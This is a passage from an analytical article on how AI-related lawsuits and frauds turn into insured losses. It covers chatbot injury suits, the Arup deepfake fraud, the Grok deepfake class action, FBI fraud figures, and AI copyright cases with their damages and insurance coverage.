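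Voice actors have done somewhat better against Lovo, a start-up that they say cloned their voices without consent. In 2025 a federal court in New York let their claims under contract law and the state's publicity law go ahead, but dismissed most of their federal claims. Telephone scammers use similar technology, but here the plaintiffs know who made the copy and can sue.

The largest employment case, Mobley v. Workday, concerns software that screens job applicants. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim over age discrimination that could include millions of applicants. It had already accepted that a vendor might be liable as the agent of the employers who use its software. A suit filed in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, another hiring platform, relies on the law governing consumer credit reports. Under that theory, the way a tool collects and scores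 applicants' data could create liability even if the tool is unbiased.

Lawsuits by individuals over wrongful arrest, housing or hiring get much less press than the copyright cases, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Lawsuits Worth Watching*. Privacy suits over website chatbots mostly target deployers. Shareholders also sue companies for overstating their AI. In Yu and Hutson's data, investors are the plaintiffs in 23 opinions, about 14 of which concern securities fraud or misleading claims about what a product could do.

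Some AI lawsuits involve no loss that a liability insurer would pay. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging Colorado's AI law on constitutional grounds. Stephen Thaler sued the US Patent and Trademark Office because it would not recognise an AI system as an inventor. The Database of AI Litigation includes disputes like Thaler's, so not every case it counts is a demand for damages.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

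Megan Garcia filed the best-known injury suit in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after forming a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. She sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with the company's two founders and Google. *Artificial intelligence on trial*, an analysis by Loughran and Jones for the risk-modelling and ratings company Moody's, identifies her suit as the first to allege bodily injury from a chatbot. It compares the suit with more than 2,700 others that blame the design of social media and gaming platforms for harm to users' mental health.

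The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service, not a product. This matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself and not from ideas or expressions within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and no way to report problems. Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat everything a chatbot produces as protected speech. She allowed the wrongful death claim but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

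On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage lawyers to bring more such cases and warned that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope.

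More cases followed. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in a California state court. By February 2026 California had about a dozen related suits over ChatGPT, which it combined into a single proceeding. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 over safety and deceptive trade practices. Ryan and colleagues expect rulings in late 2026 that could decide some of the pending product claims.

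Garcia's case will probably not test the theory further. On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that she had agreed to settle with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The parties did not disclose the terms. The Florida filing described a mediated settlement in principle that still needed final documents and court approval (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). An insurer trying to price liability for a chatbot-related death therefore has a ruling on the pleadings, but no verdict or public settlement figure.

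Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It hopes to resolve the remaining private suits and government investigations together, and it put its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It plans to sell the app and business for $24.7 million in cash and to sell Disney a technology licence for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. On 3 December, state attorneys general who oppose the sales asked for a seven-day delay to the hearing on them, which the court had set for 7 December, according to Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*. The two sales would raise $44.7 million, less than the company's low estimate of $50 million in liabilities. Families whose suits are still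 open may have to share that money with other creditors, unless a liability policy or another defendant pays.

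## How a deepfake becomes an insured loss

RAND classified 84% of its incidents as misinformation and deepfakes, but few deepfakes cost an insurer money. An insurer may have to pay when a deepfake tricks an employee into sending a policyholder's money to a fraudster, or when a person shown in a fake sues a company that has liability cover. It may also pay a claim by mistake when nobody notices that the customer's evidence is fake.

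### An employee sends the money

The best-known case is a fraud against Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm. An employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a phishing message, according to the South China Morning Post. He then joined a video call with deepfakes of the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. He put aside his earlier suspicions and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers, Fortune (2024) reported. The police learned of the fraud on 29 January 2024, after the money had gone, and had made no arrests when Hong Kong Free Press published *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). They had not seen a fake video conference used in this kind of fraud before.

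Crime insurance is the obvious cover for this kind of loss, but older crime policies deal with money that a thief takes or a hacker moves, and Arup's employee made the payments himself. Insurers have often argued that a policyholder who hands over money willingly, even when deceived, has not suffered theft as the policy defines it. Many insurers now sell a separate clause for social engineering fraud, which means tricking a person instead of breaking into a computer. The clause usually has its own limit, called a sublimit, well below the policy's overall limit.

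Suppose a firm with Arup's loss had a crime policy with a $10 million limit and a $500,000 sublimit for social engineering fraud (both figures are invented). The insurer would pay $500,000, about 2% of the loss. Crime policies usually treat a series of related acts as one loss, so the firm probably could not collect the sublimit 15 times, for $7.5 million, by arguing that it had suffered 15 losses of about $1.7 million each.

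Some clauses also require staff to confirm a payment request independently, for example by calling a number already on file. A video call with his apparent superiors must have felt like a strong check to Arup's employee, but the fraudsters had arranged the call.

Cyber insurance is no more certain to pay. Its core cover is for intrusions and data breaches, but Arup said that "none of our internal systems were compromised", according to The University of Hong Kong's *UK engineering firm Arup falls victim to £20m deepfake scam*. Kennedys, a law firm, warns in its guide *Deepfake deception* that deepfake losses can fall under narrower crime, fraud or media cover, or not be covered at all. Many cyber policies do have a section on fraudulent transfers, again commonly with a sublimit. Coalition, a cyber insurer, has paid for transfers that deepfakes induced since 2024, according to CyberScoop's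 *Organizations can now buy cyber insurance that covers deepfakes*.

Specialists disagree about which type of policy such a loss falls under. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It notes that a fake video of an executive can look like a crime, social engineering or cyber loss, and it treats ordinary crime policies as silent on AI. The Casualty Actuarial Society article *Deepfakes Put Insurers in Deep Water* finds no set rule and names five kinds of policy that might cover a deepfake loss, none of which is crime insurance.

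For stolen payments, the sublimit may matter more than whether the policy mentions AI. Cover depends mainly on whether someone deceived the employee, regardless of the software the fraudster used. Public accounts of the Arup fraud report how much was stolen but not how much, if anything, an insurer paid, so even this famous case adds little to a loss history.

### The person depicted sues

On 23 January 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI in a federal court in California. She had posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on the social network X on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini and posted the result publicly, according to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026).

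How Grok worked explains why she sued its developer. An X user could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a photograph, and Grok would publish the result as a reply. Online platforms usually defend themselves by arguing that they only host what their users post, but that is harder to argue when the company's own system produced the image. Her complaint alleges that Grok is a defective product and that xAI was negligent in omitting standard safety measures, according to ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* (2026). Garcia's lawyers made a similar product argument against Character Technologies.

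The suit now has four plaintiffs. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes an Ohio woman who alleges at least six altered images in two days and a New Jersey man who found two. The suit does not allege that the fourth plaintiff uses X. She says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor, and police have arrested him on charges related to child sexual abuse material.

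xAI has fought over the preliminaries. On 30 July the judge let the plaintiffs keep their names secret, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI also wanted to pause the case or move it to Texas, where X's terms of service tell users to sue. The judge refused both requests on 28 September, as Konnath (2026), in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, reported. After eight months the court had settled where the case would proceed and under what names, but not whether xAI was liable. It was also still only a proposed class action, so the plaintiffs could not yet sue on behalf of everyone in their position.

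The size of that class could matter more to an insurer than any one plaintiff's injury. According to the complaint, as reported by ABA Journal, more than 4.4 million images were posted in nine days, and 41% to 65% of them had sexual content. That would be between 1.8 million and 2.9 million images, though some would show the same person and others would not show a real person.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, also faces more than a dozen suits from individuals over sexual images (The Straits Times, *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok*, 2026). Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York. xAI then sued her in Texas for ignoring its terms of service, and on 20 October a judge there refused to dismiss that case (Clough, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*, 2026). She argues that she never signed the contract (Brewer, *Ashley St.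 Clair Says Summary Judgment Improper In XAI Suit*, 2026). Even arguing over where a case should be heard is expensive. A liability insurer commonly pays for its policyholder's defence as well as any damages, so a suit that fails can still be an insured loss.

Plaintiffs may prefer to sue the developer even when they know who made the images. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs, describes another proposed class action, on behalf of minors whose photographs a man turned into sexual images and videos. Police arrested him, but the suit is against xAI, whose technology he allegedly used through a phone app. A company has more money than an individual and may have insurance. SpaceX, by contrast, is suing at least two people it accuses of misusing Grok.

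Liability insurance would not cover every payment a court might order. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia wants restitution for consumers, the return of profits, and penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). Liability policies commonly exclude penalties and deliberate harm. Virginia also alleges that the company knowingly let Grok make the images and that Musk pressed staff to loosen its restrictions. Proving that would strengthen the state's case and give an insurer a reason to refuse the claim.

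### A policyholder sends fake evidence

Fake evidence can also cost an insurer money without any lawsuit or stolen payment. A policyholder photographs a dry ceiling, asks an AI tool to add water damage, and claims for the repair. (The picture isn't a deepfake in the strict sense, because it imitates nobody, but a fake video of a witness would be.)

*Insurers Filed Deepfakes Under Cybersecurity. The Risk Walked Into The Claims File* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a study that searched 76 annual reports and other filings from 49 insurers and reinsurers for signs that they had noticed the problem. Sabine VanderLinden, an insurance innovation strategist, published the search on 3 September 2026 as part of the study, called *The Speed of Trust*. It covered a dozen terms, of which "synthetic media", "synthetic identity" and "voice cloning" never appeared. Six companies mentioned deepfakes, all under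 cybersecurity. None connected them with the evidence it uses to settle claims or choose customers.

Clearspeed, which commissioned the study, sells voice-based risk assessment to insurers, so it stands to gain if they start to doubt the photographs and documents they receive. The search is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of what happens inside a claims department, because insurers write annual reports mainly for investors and regulators. Customers doctored claims long before generative AI, so an insurer could treat the new fakes as ordinary fraud without mentioning AI.

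The study also cites a Verisk survey of 300 US claims professionals from March 2026. Of these, 98% agreed that AI editing tools were increasing fraud with digital media, while 32% were very confident that they could spot a deepfake. VanderLinden calls the difference a "verification gap", but the survey measured professionals' opinions and confidence, not the number of fake claims. In the same research, 55% of Generation Z, 49% of millennials and 12% of baby boomers said they would consider a small edit to a claim photograph, though that is very different from inventing a loss.

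The nearest documented case is Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a California housing dispute. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, submitted a video they said showed a witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the face barely moved and the voice did not match the words. The file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, which contradicted the plaintiffs' account of how they made the video. She found the evidence fabricated and dismissed the case for good. A claims handler could make the same checks, though no insurer was deciding a claim in this case.

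When an insurer pays for invented water damage, it also distorts its loss history, because the fake claim makes leaks look more common than they are.

### Why most deepfakes lead to no liability claim

Liability insurance pays what a policyholder owes to someone else, and most deepfakes leave no policyholder owing anything. Scam victims seldom know whom to sue. Even if they identify the scammer, insurance may not pay, because liability policies generally exclude harm that the policyholder intended. That exclusion would also make it harder for a victim to collect from the home insurance of a man who made sexual deepfakes of her.

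Scam victims are often private individuals who lose their own savings. They are unlikely to have the crime insurance that companies buy, and an ordinary home policy may not cover money they chose to send. No commercial insurer is involved unless the victim can blame a bank, a platform or a developer.

Political deepfakes seldom give voters a claim for damages, though regulators can fine the people behind them. The US Federal Communications Commission fined a political consultant $6 million over automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice (Rosenfeld and Chamusco, 2026, *As Digital Replicas Improve, Legal Issues Grow*). Liability insurance usually wouldn't cover such a fine either.

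New laws could turn more of these harms into claims. Rosenfeld and Chamusco cite a count of 47 states that have passed deepfake laws since 2019, and 82% of those laws date from 2024 and 2025. Some create new rights to sue, while others make conduct a crime, which lets victims go to the police but doesn't change insurers' exposure. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them.

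### How much money people lose

The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, the first year the FBI tracked AI separately, it recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The table compares the AI losses with the totals for investment fraud and four kinds of fraud that typically involve impersonation. The percentages are calculated from the FBI's totals.

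| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical and customer support | $2.13 billion | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
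| All complaints, including other types | $20.88 billion | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Excluding investment fraud, the four kinds of impersonation fraud cost $6.9 billion, of which about $76 million was in cases that mentioned AI. Attributing the full amount to deepfakes would overstate the documented AI losses about ninetyfold. Using global fraud totals this way would be a bigger mistake. Mint's *Global fraud losses hit $442 billion in 2025* (2026) takes its total from INTERPOL and discusses it alongside AI, but the $442 billion covers every kind of fraud.

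The $893 million covers more than deepfakes, because the FBI's AI label includes chatbot-written emails and messages as well as cloned voices and faces. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains that analysts applied the label only if the person complaining had referred to AI. They therefore missed every cloned voice that a victim took for a real one, and may have included some ordinary frauds that a victim blamed on AI. The FBI argues that AI's share of investment losses is small because many victims fail to recognise it. Some surely do, but fraudsters ran investment scams without AI for decades, so the share may also be small because many still don't use it. The data can't separate the two explanations.

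Only a small part of the $893 million resembles Arup's loss. Investment scams make up 71% of it, and people aged 60 or over reported $352 million. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or other trusted contact to obtain a payment, makes up about 3%. It is probably the category closest to a commercial crime or cyber claim.

Within that category, 135 of 24,768 complaints mention AI. Their average loss was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for the whole category. AI may make the fraud more convincing, or criminals may save AI for richer targets. With so few complaints, one or two large thefts could also account for the difference. Arup's loss, which is not in these figures, equals 85% of the $30.3 million lost in all 135 complaints.

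Insurers may pay less than victims report losing, because some of the money comes back. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers of all kinds and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to PPC Land. Reporting the fraud quickly can therefore reduce the size of a firm's claim.

Insurers and incident responders also see few deepfakes. Coalition's incident response lead, Shelley Ma, told CyberScoop in late 2025 that 98% of the company's claims involved no advanced use of AI. Attackers still succeeded with unpatched software, phishing and faked phone numbers. The security company Sophos confirmed one deepfake in 661 cases from 2025, according to Hinton. Both findings are about a year old, and AI tools have since become cheaper and better. Ma expected small and medium-sized firms to face regular AI-enabled fraud within 12 to 24 months, a period that is only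 now beginning.

### Cover written for deepfakes

Some insurers now name deepfakes in their policies. Chubb covers them through its social engineering fraud endorsement, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society, so its cover is aimed at cases like Arup's. Coalition has added a Deepfake Response Endorsement, which deals mainly with damage to a company's reputation.

Coalition's definition covers video, images and audio that a third party creates or alters with AI and that falsely appear authentic. The fake must depict a current or former executive or employee, or misrepresent the company's products or services. Michael Phillips, Coalition's head of cyber underwriting, gave CyberScoop the example of a fake Warren Buffett promoting investment schemes, which led Berkshire Hathaway to issue public warnings. A fake of a customer or politician would not normally qualify.

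When a covered fake appears, Coalition provides a written analysis by a forensics firm, legal work to get the fake removed from online platforms, and help with crisis communications. These benefits cover response costs but don't replace the sales a company loses because customers believed the fake.

The endorsement comes with Coalition's standard nonadmitted cyber policy at no extra premium, according to IA Magazine's *Coalition Adds Deepfake Response Endorsement*. RAND read filings only from the admitted market, so it would have missed this version of the cover. Because there is no separate premium, buyers and rival insurers can't use one to infer what Coalition thinks the risk is worth. Coalition may expect few claims, or it may be willing to absorb them to win customers.

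Underwriters can also limit what they pay by checking a company's controls, and Kennedys expects them to look more closely at how it verifies executives' identities, approves transactions and trains staff. A second approver who called the London office on a known number might have stopped the transfers at Arup. An insurer can ask for this check before it has any claims data on deepfakes.

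## How a copyright suit becomes an insured loss

Copyright owners are in a stronger position than most deepfake victims, because they usually know whom to sue and do not have to prove how much the copying cost them. Their suits are harder for insurers, because the range of possible damages is very wide and it is often unclear which policy, if any, should pay.

### Training, piracy and output

A copyright owner can object when a developer copies works to train a model, when the developer keeps pirated copies, and when the model reproduces the works for users.

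An AI system cannot analyse a book without copying it, and copyright law gives the owner the exclusive right to copy it. Developers usually argue in their defence that nobody reads these copies and that the model extracts only facts and statistics, which copyright does not protect (Geddes, 2024, *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms*). Courts accepted similar reasoning for search engines and for Google's searchable scans of books. Owners reply that Google's scans helped readers find books, while a model can produce text that competes with those books.

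Piracy is a simpler complaint because a developer that downloads a novel from a pirate library has made an unlicensed copy whether or not it trains a model on it. Strike 3 Holdings, which makes adult films, is suing Meta on this ground. It says that 47 internet addresses it traced to Meta's corporate network downloaded nearly 2,400 of its films between 2018 and 2025 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Meta argued that the downloads looked like private use by individuals and that Strike 3 had not identified the models involved. Judge Eumi Lee let the case go ahead on 11 June 2026 because the alleged infringement was the downloading and sharing itself, according to Mondaq's *From Pillow Talk To Court Talk*.

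In an output claim, the copyright owner has to show that the model produced something substantially similar to the protected parts of the original. Disney's suit against Midjourney, an image generator, makes this kind of claim. News publishers also object to AI summaries of their articles, with mixed results so far. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York read about a dozen pages of summaries by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot and found them too different from the original articles in style, length and structure to infringe (Diab, 2026, *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*).

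Many plaintiffs add a claim that the developer removed the author's name or the copyright notice. Geddes puts the damages at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and owners who never registered their works can sue too. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the west, rejected such a claim from programmers who said that GitHub's coding assistant had reproduced their code without credit. The judges reasoned that generating code without a credit does not remove anything from an existing copy, according to Khurana & Khurana's *Generated, Not Copied* (2026). But insurers can't yet rule the claim out, because on 4 December the Second Circuit in New York revived a suit against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which want at least $2,500 per violation (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

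### How judges have divided over fair use

The main defence to a copyright infringement claim is fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges apply it case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market. They often focus on purpose and market effect, according to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026). Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original.

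In Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by book authors in California, Judge William Alsup treated training and piracy separately. In June 2025 he ruled that training on lawfully acquired books and scanning print books Anthropic had bought were both fair use. He ruled that downloading millions of books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and keeping them in a general-purpose library was not fair use, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The two sides agreed to settle that August, before trial.

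The resulting $1.5 billion settles the claims of owners whose books Anthropic downloaded from those two libraries, although people often describe it as payment for training. Anthropic told the court that it had used none of that material to train its commercial models. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, class members can no longer sue over past copying of the listed books, but they keep any claim over what the models produce and over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

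The Bartz litigation continues. Three law firms filed two appeals in August 2026 over who shares in the legal fees, and a class member filed another over the settlement's terms, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits.

Judge Vince Chhabria also found in 2025 that training was fair use, in Kadrey v. Meta, but only on the evidence the authors suing Meta had presented. He warned that "market dilution" from AI output could defeat the fair-use defence in a case with stronger evidence, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). Large numbers of machine-written books could reduce demand for human-written ones, even if none of them copied a particular novel. Chhabria has let the authors add a claim that Meta uploaded books to other BitTorrent users,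 and 13 authors have asked him for permission to appeal his fair-use ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

Thomson Reuters v. Ross went the other way. Ross Intelligence built a legal research tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. It trained the tool on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had prepared using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. It rejected Ross's defence because the tool had the same purpose as Westlaw and Ross could have trained it on judges' opinions, which anyone may copy. The court also counted against Ross the harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling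 on AI Training*.

The Third Circuit did not decide whether training a generative model is fair use. Ross's tool only returned existing passages from judges' opinions, and the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", as National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* reports. The point about licensing may still trouble generative AI developers, because news and music companies now sell such licences. The case has gone back to a trial court in Delaware, which has not yet decided damages. Ross no longer operates, so any liability policy it held could matter a lot to Thomson Reuters.

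The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft is still undecided. It is one of 12 lawsuits that Judge Stein is hearing together, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026). On 6 August 2026 he dismissed the newspaper's claims of contributory infringement and trademark dilution. He let its claims of direct infringement, vicarious infringement (failing to stop infringement that one has the power to prevent) and removal of copyright information proceed, according to Mondaq. OpenAI and Microsoft asked him in September to rule on fair use without a trial, and the US government has filed a statement supporting fair use for AI training.

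The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, offered the court a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the foundation argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If Stein agreed, OpenAI could win on training and still owe damages for output.

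Underwriters can't predict that ruling, but they can ask a developer where its training data came from and whether it kept any pirated copies, because both California judges treated piracy as a separate question from training.

### From $362 million to $72 billion

An owner who registered a work in time can ask for statutory damages, which the court sets within a range fixed by Congress. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. The table applies those amounts to the 482,460 works in the Bartz class.

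| Basis | Per work | Total for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement, minimum | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Wilful infringement, maximum | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

(With the round figure of 500,000 works that many accounts use, the range from $750 to $150,000 per work becomes $375 million to $75 billion.)

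Maximum statutory damages are 200 times the ordinary minimum for the same books and the same conduct. A copyright insurer has one very large AI settlement on which to base its estimates, while a car insurer can average thousands of collision claims, so one expensive wreck barely changes the result.

An insurer could simplify the Bartz case by assuming that a court would award the class either $750 or $150,000 per work. If the insurer puts the chance of the higher award at 1%, the expected total is about $1.1 billion. At 5%, it is about $4 billion. An underwriter cannot determine from any existing record which estimate is closer to the truth, yet using 5% instead of 1% more than triples the expected loss. The chance that the developer wins on fair use and owes nothing is just as hard to estimate.

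A court might well refuse to award $72 billion. When Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement, she cited an earlier ruling that huge statutory awards to a large class may violate the defendant's right to due process. Several class members had objected that $3,000 was too little when the law allowed $150,000, and she answered that they had ignored the risk of losing at trial or on appeal. The most a court would award is therefore probably less than the table shows, but no court has said what the maximum is.

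The number of works is uncertain too. Anthropic downloaded millions of books, but the class includes only those with an ISBN or Amazon identification number and a timely copyright registration. Looser rules would have made the class larger for the same conduct. The law also treats a compilation's parts as one work, so the parties can dispute whether to count a newspaper's articles or its whole issues. The publishers suing OpenAI say their claims cover 10.8 million works, according to Rijo. If all qualified, damages would total $8.1 billion even at the minimum of $750 per work.

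Small groups of owners can also bring large claims. The 350 timely opt-outs from the Bartz settlement covered only 1,802 works, or 0.4% of the list. Damages for those works would total $270 million at $150,000 each, nearly a fifth of the whole settlement, but only $1.4 million at $750 each, which may be less than the cost of defending the suits.

Plaintiffs tend to demand damages near the top of the statutory range. Strike 3 is seeking $359 million from Meta, or about $150,000 per film. The Bartz class settled for about 2% of that amount per work. So even a plaintiff's demand gives an insurer little idea of what it might pay.

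### Which policy might pay

A developer that receives a copyright complaint would probably notify several insurers at once. Its general liability policy usually covers "personal and advertising injury", which can extend to some intellectual property claims. For example, when Adidas sued the clothing brand Aviator Nation over striped designs that resembled its own, Aviator asked its general liability insurer to defend it. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the claim potentially fell within the cover, partly because Aviator had shown the clothes in social media posts that counted as advertisements, according to K&L Gates' *Fashion Advertising Case Highlights Insurance Coverage Opportunities And Pitfalls* (2026).

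Aviator still lost because its policy had a "prior publication" exclusion, which removes cover when a business began publishing substantially the same material before the policy started. An AI developer could lose cover the same way if its chatbot began reproducing the same song lyrics before the policy started.

Developers would face bigger obstacles under the standard form. It excludes most infringement of copyrights, patents and trademarks. It makes an exception for copyright infringement in the policyholder's own advertisements, but copying novels onto a server is not advertising. The form also withdraws most of this cover from companies whose business is publishing or providing internet content, which could well include chatbot companies. Some insurers now also add a generative AI exclusion.

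Media liability insurance looks more likely to cover a copyright suit. Publishers, broadcasters and advertising agencies buy it for claims over what they publish, including defamation and copyright infringement. It could cover a claim that a model showed users something close to a protected work. A claim over training is less likely to be covered, because the copying happens before the company publishes anything and a policy may cover only harm from published content.

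Some technology errors and omissions policies cover copyright claims over software or content as well as faulty services, though they commonly exclude patent and trade secret claims. A novelist's claim that a developer copied her book would have to fall under any separate intellectual property wording, because she isn't a customer complaining of bad service. Leung and colleagues list media liability and technology errors and omissions among the older lines that may contain silent AI cover. They also find that the insurers Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC are marketing AI cover relating to intellectual property and technology errors. They rely mostly on public marketing and filings, so they can't establish whether either insurer would pay a claim like Bartz.

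The insurer might also argue that the company acted deliberately. Leung and colleagues list six conditions for an insurable risk, including randomness and the absence of intentional acts, and downloading a pirate library is usually intentional. Policies typically exclude deliberate harm, and California law bars insurers from paying for a policyholder's wilful acts. A developer could reply that it meant to copy the books but honestly believed that fair use allowed it. That argument would be difficult for anyone still building a library of pirated books after Alsup's ruling.

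A court can award more than $30,000 per work only if it finds that the infringement was wilful, and that finding would give the insurer a reason to refuse payment. Insurers may therefore be least likely to pay the largest awards in the damages table.

Settling can help a policyholder because many professional and media policies exclude deliberate acts only after a final court finding, which a settlement usually avoids. The insurer may then have to contribute, or at least negotiate. It could still argue that part of the settlement replaces licence fees or purchase prices the developer should have paid originally, which are ordinary business costs.

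An insurer may owe defence costs even when it would not have to cover the damages, because a duty to defend often depends on the allegations in the complaint. Anthropic's legal bill in Bartz isn't public, but as a rough guide, the lawyers for the class valued their time at $27.1 million, including expected work up to February 2027. The judge awarded them $101.6 million from the settlement fund, partly because they had risked earning nothing. Defence costs often count against the policy limit, so long litigation could use up a modest policy before the case settles.

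### Did an insurer contribute?

No public evidence shows that an insurer paid any part of the Bartz settlement. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). That does not rule out an insurer having paid the rest. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) still described the split as unclear in May.

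Anthropic's stock-market filing doesn't show whether insurance covers any of the Bartz settlement either. The company paid $300 million in 2025 and recorded the other $1.2 billion as a liability on 30 June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Those amounts add up to the full settlement, but companies generally record what they owe separately from what they hope to recover from insurers. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* notes that Anthropic also warned investors that its insurance might not be enough for its liabilities, but the article doesn't link the warning to Bartz.

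Semafor, also summarising the Financial Times, reports conflicting figures for OpenAI's insurance against emerging AI risks, the highest being $300 million. Even if all of that covered copyright claims, it would pay only a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's. OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. If they do, the losses will be public but will not appear in insurers' claims data.

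The largest AI copyright settlement is almost useless to insurers as a loss history, because they know what Anthropic agreed to pay but not whether anyone claimed on a policy, which exclusions any insurer raised, or how much insurance paid.

### Why developers get sued, and how deployers could be

Few companies train large models, and those that do copy millions of works, so a copyright owner can join thousands of others in a class action against one well-known company. A travel agency that pays to use a model that another company trained has copied no books, and a suit against it for training would have little basis. A suit against OpenAI or Anthropic could also lead to a ruling or a licence that affects the whole market, while a suit against the travel agency would not.

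Claims over a model's output could spread liability more widely. Geddes considers a model that reproduces an author's text, and traces the chain from the maker of the dataset to the trainer, the company that adapts the model, the company that puts it into an application and the user. She argues that a deployer could be indirectly liable for infringing output because it can block certain requests or filter answers, and directly liable if it encourages infringing uses. Not knowing about the infringement may be little defense, since a person can infringe copyright without meaning to.

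Suppose a furniture shop prints an AI-generated picture of a living room in its catalogue, and the picture closely resembles a photographer's work. The photographer can easily identify the shop as a defendant but may not know which model made the image. Because the picture appeared in an advertisement, the shop's general liability policy might cover the claim, unless it has an AI exclusion. Each such loss would be much smaller than the one in Bartz, but there are far more shops than AI developers.

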